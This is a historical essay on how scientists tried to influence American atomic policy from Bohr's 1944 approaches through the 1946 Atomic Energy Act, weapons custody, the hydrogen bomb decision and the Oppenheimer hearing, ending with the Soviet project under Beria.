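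Bohr reached Roosevelt through Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice who knew the president well. According to johnw's newsletter essay *the thinkability of nuclear weapons*, Roosevelt told Frankfurter in March 1944 that the question had him "worried sick" and suggested that Bohr consult Churchill. Churchill kept Bohr waiting in London for five weeks, then saw him on 16 May for half of the promised hour. Hillsdale College's *atomic special relationship* reports that Churchill allegedly told Bohr the new bomb was just a bigger one and did not change the principles of war. Ord also attributes Churchill's response to his opposition to any concession to the Soviets. Roosevelt was much friendlier when he met Bohr on 26 August, and promised to raise the matter with Churchill.

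*The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (Roosevelt and Churchill, 1944), which the two leaders initialled at Hyde Park in September, rejected the idea of telling the world about the bomb with a view to international control. It also called for enquiries into Bohr's activities to make sure that he leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians".

Ord says that Bohr convinced Roosevelt, and that Churchill then blocked the plan. *Bush's Memo of Conference* (Bush, 1944), written three days after the agreement, makes Roosevelt seem less convinced. He was "very much disturbed" about security, and wanted to know whether anyone trusted Bohr and how Frankfurter had heard of the project. Bush and Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, both vouched for Bohr. Bush himself was confused about the proposal. He believed that Bohr wanted to threaten Germany with the bomb and then keep the peace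 through joint British and American control, which is close to the opposite of what Bohr had in mind. Roosevelt may simply have encouraged each visitor in turn.

Roosevelt had not decided how to use the bomb, though. In *Memorandum to Dr. Conant*, Bush (1944) reports that Roosevelt asked at the same meeting whether to drop it on Japan or only threaten to do so after a full-scale test in the United States. Bush said the question could wait, and Roosevelt agreed. Bush was more worried that the president was settling post-war atomic relations with Britain without his American advisers, and he told Stimson so three days later. A footnote to *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)* shows how personal the arrangement was. After Roosevelt died, American officials had no authenticated text of the Hyde Park agreement, and Stimson had to ask the British for a photocopy.

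Szilard spent a day with Bush in March 1944 discussing international control. The Nuclear World's *Scientists and Politicians* credits that conversation with prompting Bush and James Conant to propose their own control policies, which they sent to Stimson that September. If so, Szilard had more influence through Bush, with whom he often quarrelled, than through any of his approaches to presidents.

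Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, left the project. He had joined because he feared a German bomb. By his own later account, he asked to leave in late 1944, when he learned that Germany had given up its effort. He agreed not to tell his colleagues why, so his departure put no pressure on anyone.

### Szilard's visit to Byrnes

In March 1945 Szilard wrote a memorandum for Roosevelt arguing that atomic bombs would matter far more after the war than during it. Einstein again helped him, writing to the president that he had "much confidence in Szilard's judgement" (quoted in CERN Courier). Roosevelt died on 12 April before Szilard could see him.

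Szilard did not know anyone close to Harry Truman, so he got an appointment at the White House through some of the new president's old associates in Kansas City. Truman would not see him, and Szilard was sent to James Byrnes, who was about to become Secretary of State, at his home in South Carolina. As Palladium describes the meeting, Szilard argued against using the bomb on Japan, warned of an arms race, and proposed that a group of scientists advise the Cabinet directly. Byrnes didn't think scientists should discuss the matter with the Cabinet. He later wrote that Szilard's "desire to participate in policymaking made an unfavorable impression on me".

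According to Szilard, whom Ord quotes, Byrnes also said Congress would want to know what it had got for two billion dollars. Ord calls this a terrible reason for using the bomb and says it should have played no part. Still, the remark suggests that Byrnes had considered the question and had his own answer.

### The Interim Committee and its Scientific Panel

Byrnes already sat on the Interim Committee, which Stimson had set up that May to advise on atomic policy. Gosling lists the other members as Bush, Conant, Karl Compton, Ralph Bard of the Navy Department and William Clayton of the State Department. Four physicists advised the committee as a Scientific Panel: Oppenheimer, Fermi, Lawrence and Karl Compton's brother Arthur.

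It is unclear how much the committee was meant to decide. The Nuclear Museum quotes Groves, who attended several meetings, as saying that its purpose was "not so much to obtain its advice" as to reassure the public and foreign leaders about how the government had handled the matter. The museum also suggests that officials created the panel partly to calm scientists who disliked the idea of military use, citing the Franck Report and Szilard's petition as examples of their discontent. But both came after the panel was created, so they can't have prompted it.

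Stimson at least took the subject seriously. In his diary for 31 May, which Inkstick quotes, he recorded telling the committee that the bomb was "a revolutionary change in the relations of man to the universe" and might mean the doom of civilisation. The next day the committee heard from executives of four of the project's industrial contractors. According to the Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017), it then concluded that the United States should use the bomb on Japan as soon as possible, without warning, against a target of military significance.

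### The Franck Report

Compton told his Chicago staff about the committee's findings on 2 June. Within nine days, seven of them had written a reply. James Franck chaired the group, which included Szilard and the chemist Glenn Seaborg, and Eugene Rabinowitch drafted the text. Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945), in *The Franck Report*, thought they had a duty to speak because they were among the few citizens aware of a danger unknown to the rest of the world, though they did not "presume to speak authoritatively" on policy.

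The scientists began from the premise that secrecy could not preserve the American lead. Other countries knew the basic physics, and the Soviet Union very probably had uranium. They expected rivals to need three or four years to overcome the head start and eight to ten to draw level. (The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, four years later.) They also thought a larger stockpile would not protect the United States, because an enemy who feared being outgunned would be tempted to strike first. Without an international agreement, the only defence they could see was to disperse the country's industry and break up its large cities.

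The argument against a surprise attack on Japan then differed according to whether an international agreement was possible. If it was, it would be better to show the bomb first to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island, because other countries would hardly trust a government that had secretly built such a weapon and suddenly used it. The United States might still use it on Japan afterwards, if the United Nations and the American public approved. If an agreement was impossible, the United States should put off even a demonstration and use the time to extend its lead, because an arms race would begin in earnest the morning after the bomb first appeared.

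This second branch is weaker because it depends on the secret holding for several more years, and Franck and colleagues admitted that enough might leak to start the race anyway. They also doubted that the first bombs would break Japan's will to fight, but this was a military judgement, for which they had less evidence than for their judgements about physics.

Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. The Interim Committee had by then asked its panel whether a harmless demonstration could persuade Japan to surrender. The panel's reply of 16 June, *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945), reported that scientists disagreed. Some wanted a purely technical demonstration because they hoped to outlaw the weapon. Others wanted immediate military use to save American lives, and believed it would also make later wars less likely. The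 panel leaned towards the second group. Its members could propose no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use".

The Interim Committee's scientific panel asked for one diplomatic step: telling the Soviet Union, France and China beforehand that atomic weapons might soon be ready, and inviting suggestions for cooperation. The panel ended by saying that its members, as scientists, had "no proprietary rights" in the matter and no claim to special competence in solving political, social or military problems. On 21 June the Interim Committee confirmed its earlier conclusion, according to Wikipedia's *Franck Report* article.

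The scientists were divided as well as excluded, and their opinions shifted over time. In early 1944 Szilard himself had feared that the bomb would have to be used for the sake of the peace that followed, because otherwise the public would not understand what it was. Edward Teller, who had helped him with the Einstein letter, made a similar argument in July 1945.

Officials censored the Franck Report before releasing it (Wellerstein, 2012, *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*). A censor inked out one sentence and reduced the bomb's stated destructiveness from a million times that of a rocket bomb to a thousand times. Where the scientists had written that the decision should not be left to "military tacticians alone", he substituted a phrase about considerations of military tactics.

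### The July petition

Szilard next tried to show how many scientists objected. The first draft of his petition, dated 3 July, called atomic bombs "a means for the ruthless annihilation of cities" (Mitchell, *The First Nuclear Protest*) and asked Truman to rule out using them in the present phase of the war. Szilard sent copies to Oak Ridge and Los Alamos. In his cover letter, he admitted that the petition might have little chance of changing anything, but he wanted scientists to put their moral objections on record. He pointed out that many of them blamed ordinary Germans for not speaking out, even though Germans would have faced far greater risks by doing so (Szilard, 1945, *Szilard petition, cover letter*).

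The final version, dated 17 July, was milder. *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945) asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan, knowing them, had refused to surrender. Even then, it asked him to weigh the moral responsibilities involved, including that of setting a precedent. Szilard and 69 others at the Chicago laboratory signed it. They included an assistant director, the head of the biology division and the physicist Eugene Wigner, but many were junior chemists and research assistants. Of the seven people who wrote the Franck Report, only Szilard and J. J. Nickson signed.

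Neither Truman nor Stimson saw the petition before Hiroshima, according to the Nuclear Museum's introduction to *Szilard Petition*. Ord writes that it went through Byrnes, who opposed it. The more common account is that Szilard gave it to Compton to send through Army channels, and that Groves held it until 1 August, when Truman was still in Europe. Groves had already written to Cherwell on 4 July for advice on how to deal with Szilard, whom the FBI was following at the time.

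Ord also says that Groves dismissed many of the signatories. The evidence is suggestive but thin. The archives hold two undated lists of the signers, divided into "Important" and "Not Important", with the dates on which many left the project. Gene Dannen, who has published the petition and related documents online, infers that officials used the lists for retaliation. That is plausible, but a wartime laboratory would have lost many of its staff in 1945 and 1946 in any case.

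The Potsdam Declaration of 26 July called on Japan to surrender, and Truman later maintained that he had given due warning. But the declaration fell well short of what the petitioners wanted, because it did not mention a new weapon and repeated the demand for unconditional surrender.

### Szilard's "Bund"

Szilard hoped for much more than a hearing for scientists. In the 1920s he had imagined a society called the Bund, German for "league", which would choose gifted teenagers and train them to think independently about humanity's largest problems. Members would live on very little money, and many would take a vow of celibacy. They would work in cells of a few dozen and move into key positions in the main institutions. Palladium quotes Szilard's description of "a spiritual leadership class with inner cohesion which would renew itself on its own". He wrote that it would "represent the state"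 rather than be a political party.

Szilard wished for rule by a scientific elite more openly than almost anyone else connected with the bomb, but nothing of the kind existed, and he never founded the Bund. He asked the government for a liaison post in 1939 and an advisory group in 1945, and got neither. He also had no means of capturing political power. By the summer of 1945 the first bombs were almost finished, so even a strike by the Chicago scientists would have changed little.

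### Why the scientists failed

*The Scientists, the Statesmen, and the Bomb*, a report by Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis, argues that Szilard and Bohr had prestige, expertise and access to powerful people, but officials could still ignore them because neither man had official standing. It concludes that the only reliable way to affect a decision is to be the person who makes it.

In the Palladium essay, Lerangis compares Szilard with Bush. Bush had also gone around the normal channels when he founded his research agency in 1940, and in his memoirs he accepted the charge that it was "an end run". But he had first won over people in the Army, Congress and the White House, and he had university administrators ready to staff the agency. Szilard could collect signatures but had no organisation behind him. Lerangis also thinks Szilard expected authority to follow from expertise. *The Power of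 the Individual*, in Issues in Science and Technology, instead describes him as knowing that even good ideas needed vigorous promotion.

Some of the evidence fits this explanation well. Byrnes objected as much to Szilard's wish to take part as to his proposals, the petition stalled on its way up the chain of command, and Bush received a garbled version of Bohr's plan. Byrnes treated even Oppenheimer much the same way. A U.S. State Department record shows that in October 1945 he said Oppenheimer neither knew the facts of international affairs nor had responsibility for them, and that the American people had elected Truman.

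The rival explanation is that officials heard the arguments and disagreed, and it seems stronger for the bombing of Japan. Roosevelt had himself raised the idea of only threatening to use the bomb. Stimson understood that the bomb might end civilisation, and the Interim Committee asked for a demonstration plan before it reaffirmed its advice. The four members of the scientific panel had the access and standing that Szilard lacked, and they recommended military use. Ralph Bard's case is perhaps the best test, because he was a full member of the committee. On 27 June he dissented in writing and asked that Japan get two or three days' warning, but his standing did not change the result.

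Burja and Lerangis's conclusion is therefore too strong if it means that outsiders can't persuade anyone. Bush changed his mind about the bomb's feasibility partly because physicists kept pressing him, and he took up the idea of international control after talking to Szilard. Bohr's case is harder to judge, since Churchill understood enough of the plan to reject it, while Roosevelt may never have made up his mind.

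## Civilian control of atomic energy in the United States after 1946

The scientists who had failed to change how the United States used the bomb had much more influence in the autumn of 1945, when Congress began to consider who should run the programme in peacetime. The bomb was no longer secret, so they could oppose a bill in public.

### The May-Johnson bill

Two War Department lawyers, Kenneth Royall and William Marbury, had drafted the bill for the Interim Committee in the last months of the war. Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced it on 3 October 1945, with Truman's support. It proposed nine part-time commissioners, with a full-time administrator and deputy to run the programme from day to day. Both the administrator and the deputy could be serving military officers. Royall and Marbury wanted experts to control atomic energy with as little political interference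 as possible, so they gave the commissioners indefinite terms and limited the president's power to remove them.

May allowed one day of hearings, on 9 October. Gosling writes that Groves, Bush and Conant testified that the commission needed sweeping powers because only government control could prevent misuse. Lawrence, Fermi and Oppenheimer also found the bill acceptable, though Oppenheimer had some misgivings. Opposition came mostly from the laboratories at Chicago and Oak Ridge, where many people expected the Army's wartime rules to continue indefinitely.

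The best argument against the May-Johnson bill was about accountability. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* quotes a petition objecting that neither the commission nor its administrator would answer to the president, and that both would be "virtually immune from outside criticism" because their own security rules could conceal whatever a critic might want to examine. The dispute soon became known as one between civilian and military control. That label is a little misleading, because the bill also allowed for civilian control, but it made a complicated bill easy to campaign against.

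Szilard, Edward Condon and Harold Urey went to Washington to lobby. Scientists from the wartime sites formed a federation, later the Federation of American Scientists, which had a small office and one secretary. The League of Women Voters and the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a large group of trade unions, backed them. TIME's *The Atomic Age* reported that some scientists talked of breaking the Army's security regulations to force a showdown. May agreed to a second day of hearings, and by the end of the year Truman had withdrawn his support for May's bill.

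The historian Donald Strickland, quoted by the American Physical Society, called the scientists' campaign "the first large confrontation of scientists and politicians in American history". The scientists had help from Senator Arthur Vandenberg, who held up the bill in the Senate, and from John Snyder, a senior adviser who gave Truman a critical analysis of it. But without the protests, Representative May might well have got the bill through before most members of Congress had studied it. This was ordinary lobbying rather than political capture, because the scientists won by persuading people who could have refused them, and the decision concerned their own programme.

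### How the McMahon bill changed

Brien McMahon, a first-term senator from Connecticut, became chairman of a new Senate committee on atomic energy, which hired Condon as its adviser and spent weeks learning nuclear physics. On 20 December McMahon introduced a bill with full-time civilian commissioners and generous rules on publishing research. Groves opposed it. According to Gosling, his objections included weak security, too small a role for the armed forces and civilian custody of the weapons. Groves also thought more eminent people would serve as commissioners if the work were part-time.

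In February 1946 news broke that a Soviet cipher clerk, Igor Gouzenko, had defected in Canada and exposed a spy ring. Groves told McMahon's committee in private that a British physicist had passed information about the Manhattan Project to Soviet agents. Members who already wanted stricter secrecy now had a much stronger case. The bill's "Dissemination of Information" section became "Control of Information". Wellerstein's timeline *Liminal 1946* (Restricted Data, 2013) dates both the new secrecy rules and the creation of a military liaison committee to April. The House then added compulsory FBI investigations.

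The scientists' leaders were wary of coming under suspicion themselves. According to Brotherhood of the Bomb's *Notes for Chapter Nine*, Willie Higinbotham, who ran the federation's Washington office, met FBI agents every week in a coffee shop and briefed them on another advocacy group that the Bureau suspected of communist ties. After the House vote in July, the physicist Wendell Furry told The Harvard Crimson that the bill was "terrible but not as bad as it might have been". Truman signed it on 1 August. The law gave the scientists the civilian control they had argued for, but they largely lost the argument about secrecy.

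### What the 1946 Act set up

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created an Atomic Energy Commission of five full-time members. The president appointed them with the Senate's consent and could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. On 1 January 1947 the Commission took over the Manhattan Project's plants, laboratories, contracts and bombs, along with more than 5,000 direct employees and more than 50,000 contractor employees. A General Advisory Committee of nine civilians advised the Commission on scientific and technical matters.

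The Act made the Commission the owner of all fissionable material in the country, including any that a private laboratory might lawfully produce. The Commission also owned every plant that could make enough for a bomb. Researchers could borrow material, but never enough for a weapon. Companies could still mine uranium ore, but they needed a licence to sell it. Each year the president had to decide how much fissionable material the Commission would produce and give his express consent before it could make weapons.

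Private inventors lost most of their usual patent rights in atomic energy. Nobody could patent an invention useful only for producing fissionable material or for atomic weapons, and the Act revoked existing patents of this kind and compensated their owners. Anyone who made such an invention had to describe it to the Commission, normally within sixty days. Inventors could keep patents for civilian uses, but the Commission could license those patents to others for a reasonable fee.

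These rules made the atomic industry a state monopoly. Congress loosened them in 1954. According to Buck, an Energy Department historian, this made a private nuclear industry possible and let the United States share the technology with other countries. But until 1964, companies that built reactors under the new law could not own the fuel and had to use the government's.

The armed forces kept a formal role in the Commission's decisions and could delay them, but could not overrule them. A military officer had to direct the Commission's Division of Military Application, and a Military Liaison Committee represented the War and Navy Departments. The Commission had to consult this committee on every matter the committee considered military. If the officers objected to something the Commission did or failed to do, they could appeal to their own secretaries, and either secretary could take the dispute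 to the president, whose decision was final.

### Restricted Data

The Act defined Restricted Data as "all data" on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material or using that material to generate power, except information that the Commission decided it could safely publish. Atomic information was therefore secret from the moment anyone thought of it, whereas most government secrets become secret only when an official classifies a document. Lawyers and historians call this "born secret" or "born classified", and the House Committee on Government Operations later printed a study of it by Richard Hewlett, the Commission's chief historian.

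The penalties depended on intent. Someone who disclosed Restricted Data to injure the United States could face death or life imprisonment, but only if the jury recommended either sentence. The maximum was ten years for someone who merely had reason to believe that the information would be used to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. Prosecution required the express direction of the Attorney General.

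Before the Commission or its contractors gave a new person access, the FBI had to investigate the person's "character, associations, and loyalty". The Commission then decided whether access would endanger national security. A physicist's associations included friends and former political allies, so officials had a legal reason to examine most of his life. Checks also spread to people whose work was not secret. In August 1949 the Senate passed an amendment requiring an FBI investigation of everyone who held one of the Commission's research fellowships, as the Federation of American Scientists' *F.A.S. Newsletter* (1949) reported with some alarm.

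Wellerstein, in Restricted Data's *About the blog*, describes the result as a "separate and parallel system of secrecy", unlike any other kind of national security information in the United States. It was awkward for the armed forces, which needed to know how to store and use nuclear weapons. According to Arvin Quist's *Security Classification of Information*, the 1954 law led to a second category, Formerly Restricted Data. This mostly covers the military use of the weapons and, despite its name, is still secret, but the forces can protect it much as they protect their other secrets. The government has rarely tested the system in court against private citizens.

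Secrecy also affected the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, because the Senate passed it without knowing about the wartime agreements with Britain. The Act banned exchanges of atomic information with other countries, even though Roosevelt had promised Churchill that cooperation would continue after the war. In 1952, when Britain was about to test its own bomb, Senator McMahon told Churchill that there would have been no such Act if the senators had seen the agreements.

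### The Joint Committee

During the war, only seven members of Congress had known what the atomic programme's funding was for. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to oversee the programme, with nine senators and nine representatives. No more than five members from each chamber could belong to the same party. The Atomic Energy Commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", which meant reporting to it without waiting to be asked. The committee could summon witnesses and use the staff and information of any executive department.

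The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy could write legislation, which was very unusual for a joint committee. Others have mostly studied subjects and reported on them. Every bill that dealt mainly with atomic energy went to this committee, which reported to both houses. Other members of Congress seldom had the secret information they needed to challenge its recommendations. This gave the committee an advantage over the rest of Congress similar to the one General Leslie Groves had over his superiors when he ran the Manhattan Project.

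The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy partly solved the problem of overseeing secret work, because it gave elected politicians the clearance, the staff and the legal right to know what the Atomic Energy Commission was doing. But people who spend years on one programme tend to believe in it, and the committee usually pressed the Commission for more weapons and reactors.

The Commission was politically weak. Its first chairman, David Lilienthal, had run the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public electricity and development agency, and conservative senators distrusted him. *Atomic Shield* (Hewlett and Duncan, 1972), the official history of the period, devotes much of its opening chapters to the struggle over his confirmation. It also quotes a furious 1948 letter from the physicist Louis Ridenour, who blamed the Commission's failings on its reluctance to do anything "unpalatable to ultraconservative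 members of the Congress or of the armed forces". Hewlett had access to classified files, but *The President and the Bomb* warns that Commission officials could change his text, so the criticism it contains is probably not exaggerated.

Congress broke up the Commission in 1975, partly because critics objected that one agency was both promoting nuclear power and regulating its safety. It abolished the Joint Committee two years later.

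### How the armed forces got the bombs back

In 1947 the civilian Atomic Energy Commission owned the country's nuclear weapons, and the Air Force was supposed to drop them. This arrangement was workable because the plutonium core of the early bombs was a separate piece, small enough to carry by hand, and the bombs could not produce a nuclear explosion without it. The Commission could keep the cores in guarded vaults until the president ordered their release.

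The armed forces argued that it was hard to prepare for war with weapons they did not possess. In July 1948, James Forrestal, the first Secretary of Defense, asked Truman to transfer the stockpile to the military. Truman refused. According to Forrestal's diary, he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to decide when to drop a bomb.

Truman himself began to relax civilian custody after the Korean War broke out in June 1950. He first let the forces store bombs without cores overseas, and in April 1951 he transferred nine cores to the Air Force. Eisenhower went much further, and by the end of the decade the armed forces had most of the stockpile. The Soviet Union had bombers and hydrogen weapons by the mid-1950s, and Eisenhower's commanders feared that a surprise attack would leave no time to collect cores from civilian vaults. Newer weapons also came with the core sealed inside, so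 the Commission could no longer keep the cores while the Air Force held the rest of each weapon. Lyndon Johnson gave the armed forces the remaining finished weapons in 1967.

Groves lost the argument about custody in 1946, but one sentence in the Act let later presidents reverse the outcome through these transfers without a new vote in Congress.

American weapons were least secure in Europe, where they sat on the aircraft and missiles of allied countries. In 1960 members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured the bases. *Nuclear Weapons Security Crises* (Sokolski and Tertrais, 2013) reports that the only protection against theft or unauthorised use was a single 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. The visit helped bring about the permissive action link, a coded lock built into a weapon that keeps its arming circuit open, so the weapon can't detonate until someone enters the right code.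 Kennedy ordered the locks for American weapons assigned to NATO in 1962.

Coded locks partly replace the earlier system of civilian custody because they again separate possession of a bomb from the ability to set it off. A rebellious officer or a thief could seize the weapon and still lack the code. However, military command posts, rather than a civilian agency, hold the codes, so the locks restrain junior commanders much more than senior ones.

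Commanders also disliked anything that might stop a weapon from working in war. Feaver calls this the "always/never" dilemma: a weapon should always fire when the proper authority orders it and never fire otherwise. A lock that makes a weapon less likely to fire without an order also makes it slightly less certain to fire when ordered. Sokolski and Tertrais cite his view that governments tend to err on the side of "always". About half of the American weapons in Europe still had old four-digit locks in the early 1980s, and until the early 1990s the crew of an American missile submarine could physically launch its missiles without any code from outside. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer, said the Air Force had for years set the unlocking codes of its Minuteman missiles to a row of zeros, a claim the Air Force has disputed.

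### The hydrogen bomb, 1949–50

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, years before most American officials expected it. In October, Lewis Strauss, a former banker and one of the five commissioners, wrote to his colleagues that the country needed a "quantum jump". He meant the hydrogen bomb, then known as the Super. It would use a fission bomb to make light atoms fuse, and its explosive power had no obvious limit. Edward Teller had been promoting the idea since 1942, but nobody yet had a working design.

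The Commission asked its General Advisory Committee, which Oppenheimer chaired, for advice on the Super, a proposed hydrogen bomb. Eight of the committee's nine members met in Washington at the end of October 1949 and heard from the diplomat George Kennan, General Omar Bradley and several physicists. The General Advisory Committee (1949) recommended that the country produce more fissionable material. It thought that a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the Super within five years, but all eight members opposed making that effort.

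Their reasons were partly technical. The Super needed tritium, a form of hydrogen made in reactors, and every reactor used for tritium would produce less plutonium for fission bombs. But the main objection was moral. Six members, including Oppenheimer and Conant, wrote that the country should never build the weapon, because its size would make it a means of killing whole populations. They did not think a Soviet Super would change this, since the United States could retaliate with its large stock of fission bombs. Fermi and Rabi, in a separate statement, called the Super "an evil thing considered in any light". They wanted the president to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it, and expected that existing instruments could detect a test by any country that broke the pledge.

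Commissioners Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth opposed developing the hydrogen bomb, while Strauss and Gordon Dean were more favourable. In their November report to Truman, printed in the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, the commissioners noted that the Commission ordinarily took full responsibility for developing new weapons, but wrote that this problem "cannot, of course, be finally resolved within the Commission". It involved foreign policy and the survival of cities, so they were probably right to pass it on.

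Strauss and Teller had strong allies. Teller, Lawrence and the physicist Luis Alvarez took their case for the hydrogen bomb to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, now chaired by McMahon. McMahon, who had made his name by taking the atomic bomb out of the Army's control, urged Truman to build the far larger weapon. The committee's staff director, William Borden, was just as keen, and the committee had its staff study the weapon that autumn. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also wanted the United States to find out whether it would work. The public knew almost nothing about this until Senator Johnson, the co-sponsor of the 1945 bill, let part of the secret slip on television.

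Truman asked Lilienthal, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Defense Secretary Louis Johnson to advise him on the hydrogen bomb. At a meeting of about seven minutes on 31 January 1950, they recommended that he continue the work, although Lilienthal explained his doubts. Truman asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, and when the three men said yes, he decided to go ahead.

Teller had little to do with the final meeting on whether to pursue the hydrogen bomb. Truman was concerned about the Soviet Union, and most of his military and diplomatic advisers agreed with him. He overruled the nine scientists appointed under the law to advise on such matters, even though those who met were unanimous and some were very famous. Teller's supporters won because they were urging something that powerful officials already wanted. Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a workable design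 only in 1951, so Truman had made his decision without knowing whether anyone could build the bomb. The United States tested a hydrogen device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union had a comparable weapon three years later.

### The Oppenheimer hearing

Oppenheimer left the General Advisory Committee in 1952 but remained a consultant to the Commission, with a security clearance. In November 1953 Borden, who had recently left the Joint Committee's staff, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was "more probably than not" a Soviet agent. Most of Borden's evidence was old. The Commission had known about Oppenheimer's communist friends and relatives for years. Lilienthal read the FBI's report on Oppenheimer in 1947, according to NR-HA, a site on the history of the nuclear navy, and the Commission then kept Oppenheimer on. But by 1953 Eisenhower was president, Senator Joseph McCarthy was hunting for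 communists in the government, and Strauss was chairman of the Commission. Eisenhower ordered a "blank wall" between Oppenheimer and all secret information.

Strauss offered Oppenheimer the chance to resign quietly, and he refused. The Commission's general manager, Kenneth Nichols, who had been Groves's district engineer during the war, sent Oppenheimer a letter of charges. Nearly all the charges concerned his left-wing associations before and during the war, including the false story he had told Army investigators to protect Haakon Chevalier. The last charge was that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb on moral, technical and political grounds, and had kept opposing it after Truman's decision.

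A three-man board heard the case in April and May 1954. Gordon Gray, a university president and former Secretary of the Army, chaired it, and the other members were Thomas Morgan, an industrialist, and Ward Evans, a chemist. The hearing was officially an inquiry rather than a trial, which worked against Oppenheimer. The board spent a week beforehand reading FBI files with the Commission's lawyer, Roger Robb, on hand. Oppenheimer's lawyer, Lloyd Garrison, had no clearance, so he could not see many of the documents and had to leave the room when witnesses discussed secrets. Robb could surprise Oppenheimer with transcripts of interviews from ten years earlier. The FBI was also listening to Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers and passing reports to Strauss.

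Oppenheimer seriously damaged his case by admitting that he had lied to the investigators in 1943. Groves, who had cleared him that year because the project needed him, testified that he would not clear him under the current law's stricter standard. Teller said he believed Oppenheimer was loyal, but would prefer to see the country's vital interests "in hands which I understand better, and therefore trust more". Bush told the board that the charge about the hydrogen bomb looked like putting a man on trial for his opinions. Rabi thought the proceeding unnecessary, because Oppenheimer was only a consultant: "if you don't want to consult the guy, you don't consult him, period."

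The board voted two to one against Oppenheimer. Gray and Morgan found him loyal and unusually discreet with secrets, but they objected to his associations and lack of candour, and found his conduct over the hydrogen bomb disturbing. The Commission then voted four to one against him on 29 June, the day before his contract was due to expire. Its majority opinion left out the hydrogen bomb and relied on his associations and defects of character. The dissenters, Evans on the board and Smyth on the Commission, were each the only scientist in their group.

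Strauss published the transcript, *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, although witnesses had testified on the understanding that the Commission would keep it confidential. Nearly 500 people at Los Alamos signed a protest, and many physicists refused to speak to Teller. A scientific adviser could now see that he might lose his clearance and his reputation if he gave unwelcome advice and had a past that could be held against him. It is hard to measure how many people kept quiet as a result. The hearing destroyed Oppenheimer's standing as an independent voice on secret matters, but other scientists continued to advise the government. Within a few years Rabi and Bethe, who had both testified for Oppenheimer, had considerable influence over Eisenhower's policy.

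In December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm annulled the Commission's 1954 decision to deny him a security clearance. She found that the Commission had broken its own rules and treated him unfairly, but she did not reconsider whether he should have had a clearance.

### Eisenhower's warning and Nixon's answer

The launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik in October 1957 brought scientists back into favour. Eisenhower appointed James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, as his science adviser and moved a group of outside scientists into the White House as the President's Science Advisory Committee. He relied on them partly for a second expert opinion on what the armed services and weapons laboratories told him when he couldn't judge it himself.

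Eisenhower had reason to want a new advisory committee. In June 1957 Strauss brought Teller and Lawrence to tell him that further tests would lead to "clean" bombs with almost no radioactive fallout. Eisenhower, who had been considering a test ban, became noticeably more hesitant. This may be the best example from these years of weapons scientists using their technical authority to influence a decision beyond their programme. But the new committee advised him that a ban need not harm American security, and he suspended testing in 1958.

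In his farewell address of 17 January 1961, Eisenhower warned against the influence of a "military-industrial complex" and then said that public policy could become "the captive of a scientific-technological elite". Herbert York, a physicist who had directed the Pentagon's research, later asked him whom he had in mind, and Eisenhower named Teller and the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun. Both men were skilled at appealing to Congress and the press for larger programmes, though neither could give orders to the government. In the same passage of the address, Eisenhower warned of the opposite danger, that federal money might come to dominate the country's scholars.

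Several members of Richard Nixon's science advisory committee opposed his plans for missile defence. One of them, Richard Garwin, also testified to Congress against the supersonic airliner that the administration wanted to build, and Congress cut off its funding in 1971. Garwin said he was speaking for himself, but Nixon's staff thought a president's advisers should not help defeat his programmes. After his re-election, Nixon accepted the members' customary resignations and appointed nobody to replace them. In 1973 he abolished the committee and the White House science office, which showed how easily a president could do without them. Congress created a new office in 1976.

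Nixon's decision is a better guide to the power of American scientists than Eisenhower's warning. Scientists could delay a bill in 1945, and they helped Congress defeat an aircraft programme in 1971, but both times they supplied arguments to the elected politicians who had the votes. When they disagreed with a president who had made up his mind, he could ignore them, revoke their clearances or close their committee. Eisenhower's phrase fits a narrower group, the scientists and managers who wanted larger programmes and had allies in the armed forces, industry and the Joint Committee. Teller was influential for decades, but much of his influence depended on those allies' support, and it was greatest when he asked for weapons they already wanted.

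## The Soviet atomic project under the secret police

Soviet physicists had no safe way to oppose Stalin, and from 1945 they worked for Lavrenty Beria, who had run the secret police since 1938. American scientists who disagreed with a president, by contrast, could testify to Congress, sign a protest or return to their universities.

Soviet physicists did not depend on the secret police for their knowledge of physics. In *The Soviet Atomic Bomb*, Shamberg (2001) describes a strong pre-war school of physics that had Europe's first cyclotron (a machine that accelerates particles), in Leningrad. He objects to accounts that give spies the main credit for the Soviet bomb. Igor Kurchatov, a nuclear physicist from Leningrad, had led a bomb project since early 1943, but it stayed small until the Americans destroyed Hiroshima.

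### The edict of 20 August 1945

Two weeks after Hiroshima, the Soviet State Defense Committee (1945), Stalin's war cabinet, issued an edict that put all work on uranium and atomic energy under a nine-member Special Committee chaired by Beria. Six other members were politicians and managers, including Georgy Malenkov, a party leader close to Stalin, Nikolai Voznesensky, who ran the state planning agency, and Avraami Zavenyagin, one of Beria's deputies in the interior ministry. The only scientists were Kurchatov and the physicist Pyotr Kapitsa, and nobody came from the high command. Eight of the eleven members of a separate Technical Council were scientists, but the council only examined proposals before the committee decided on them.

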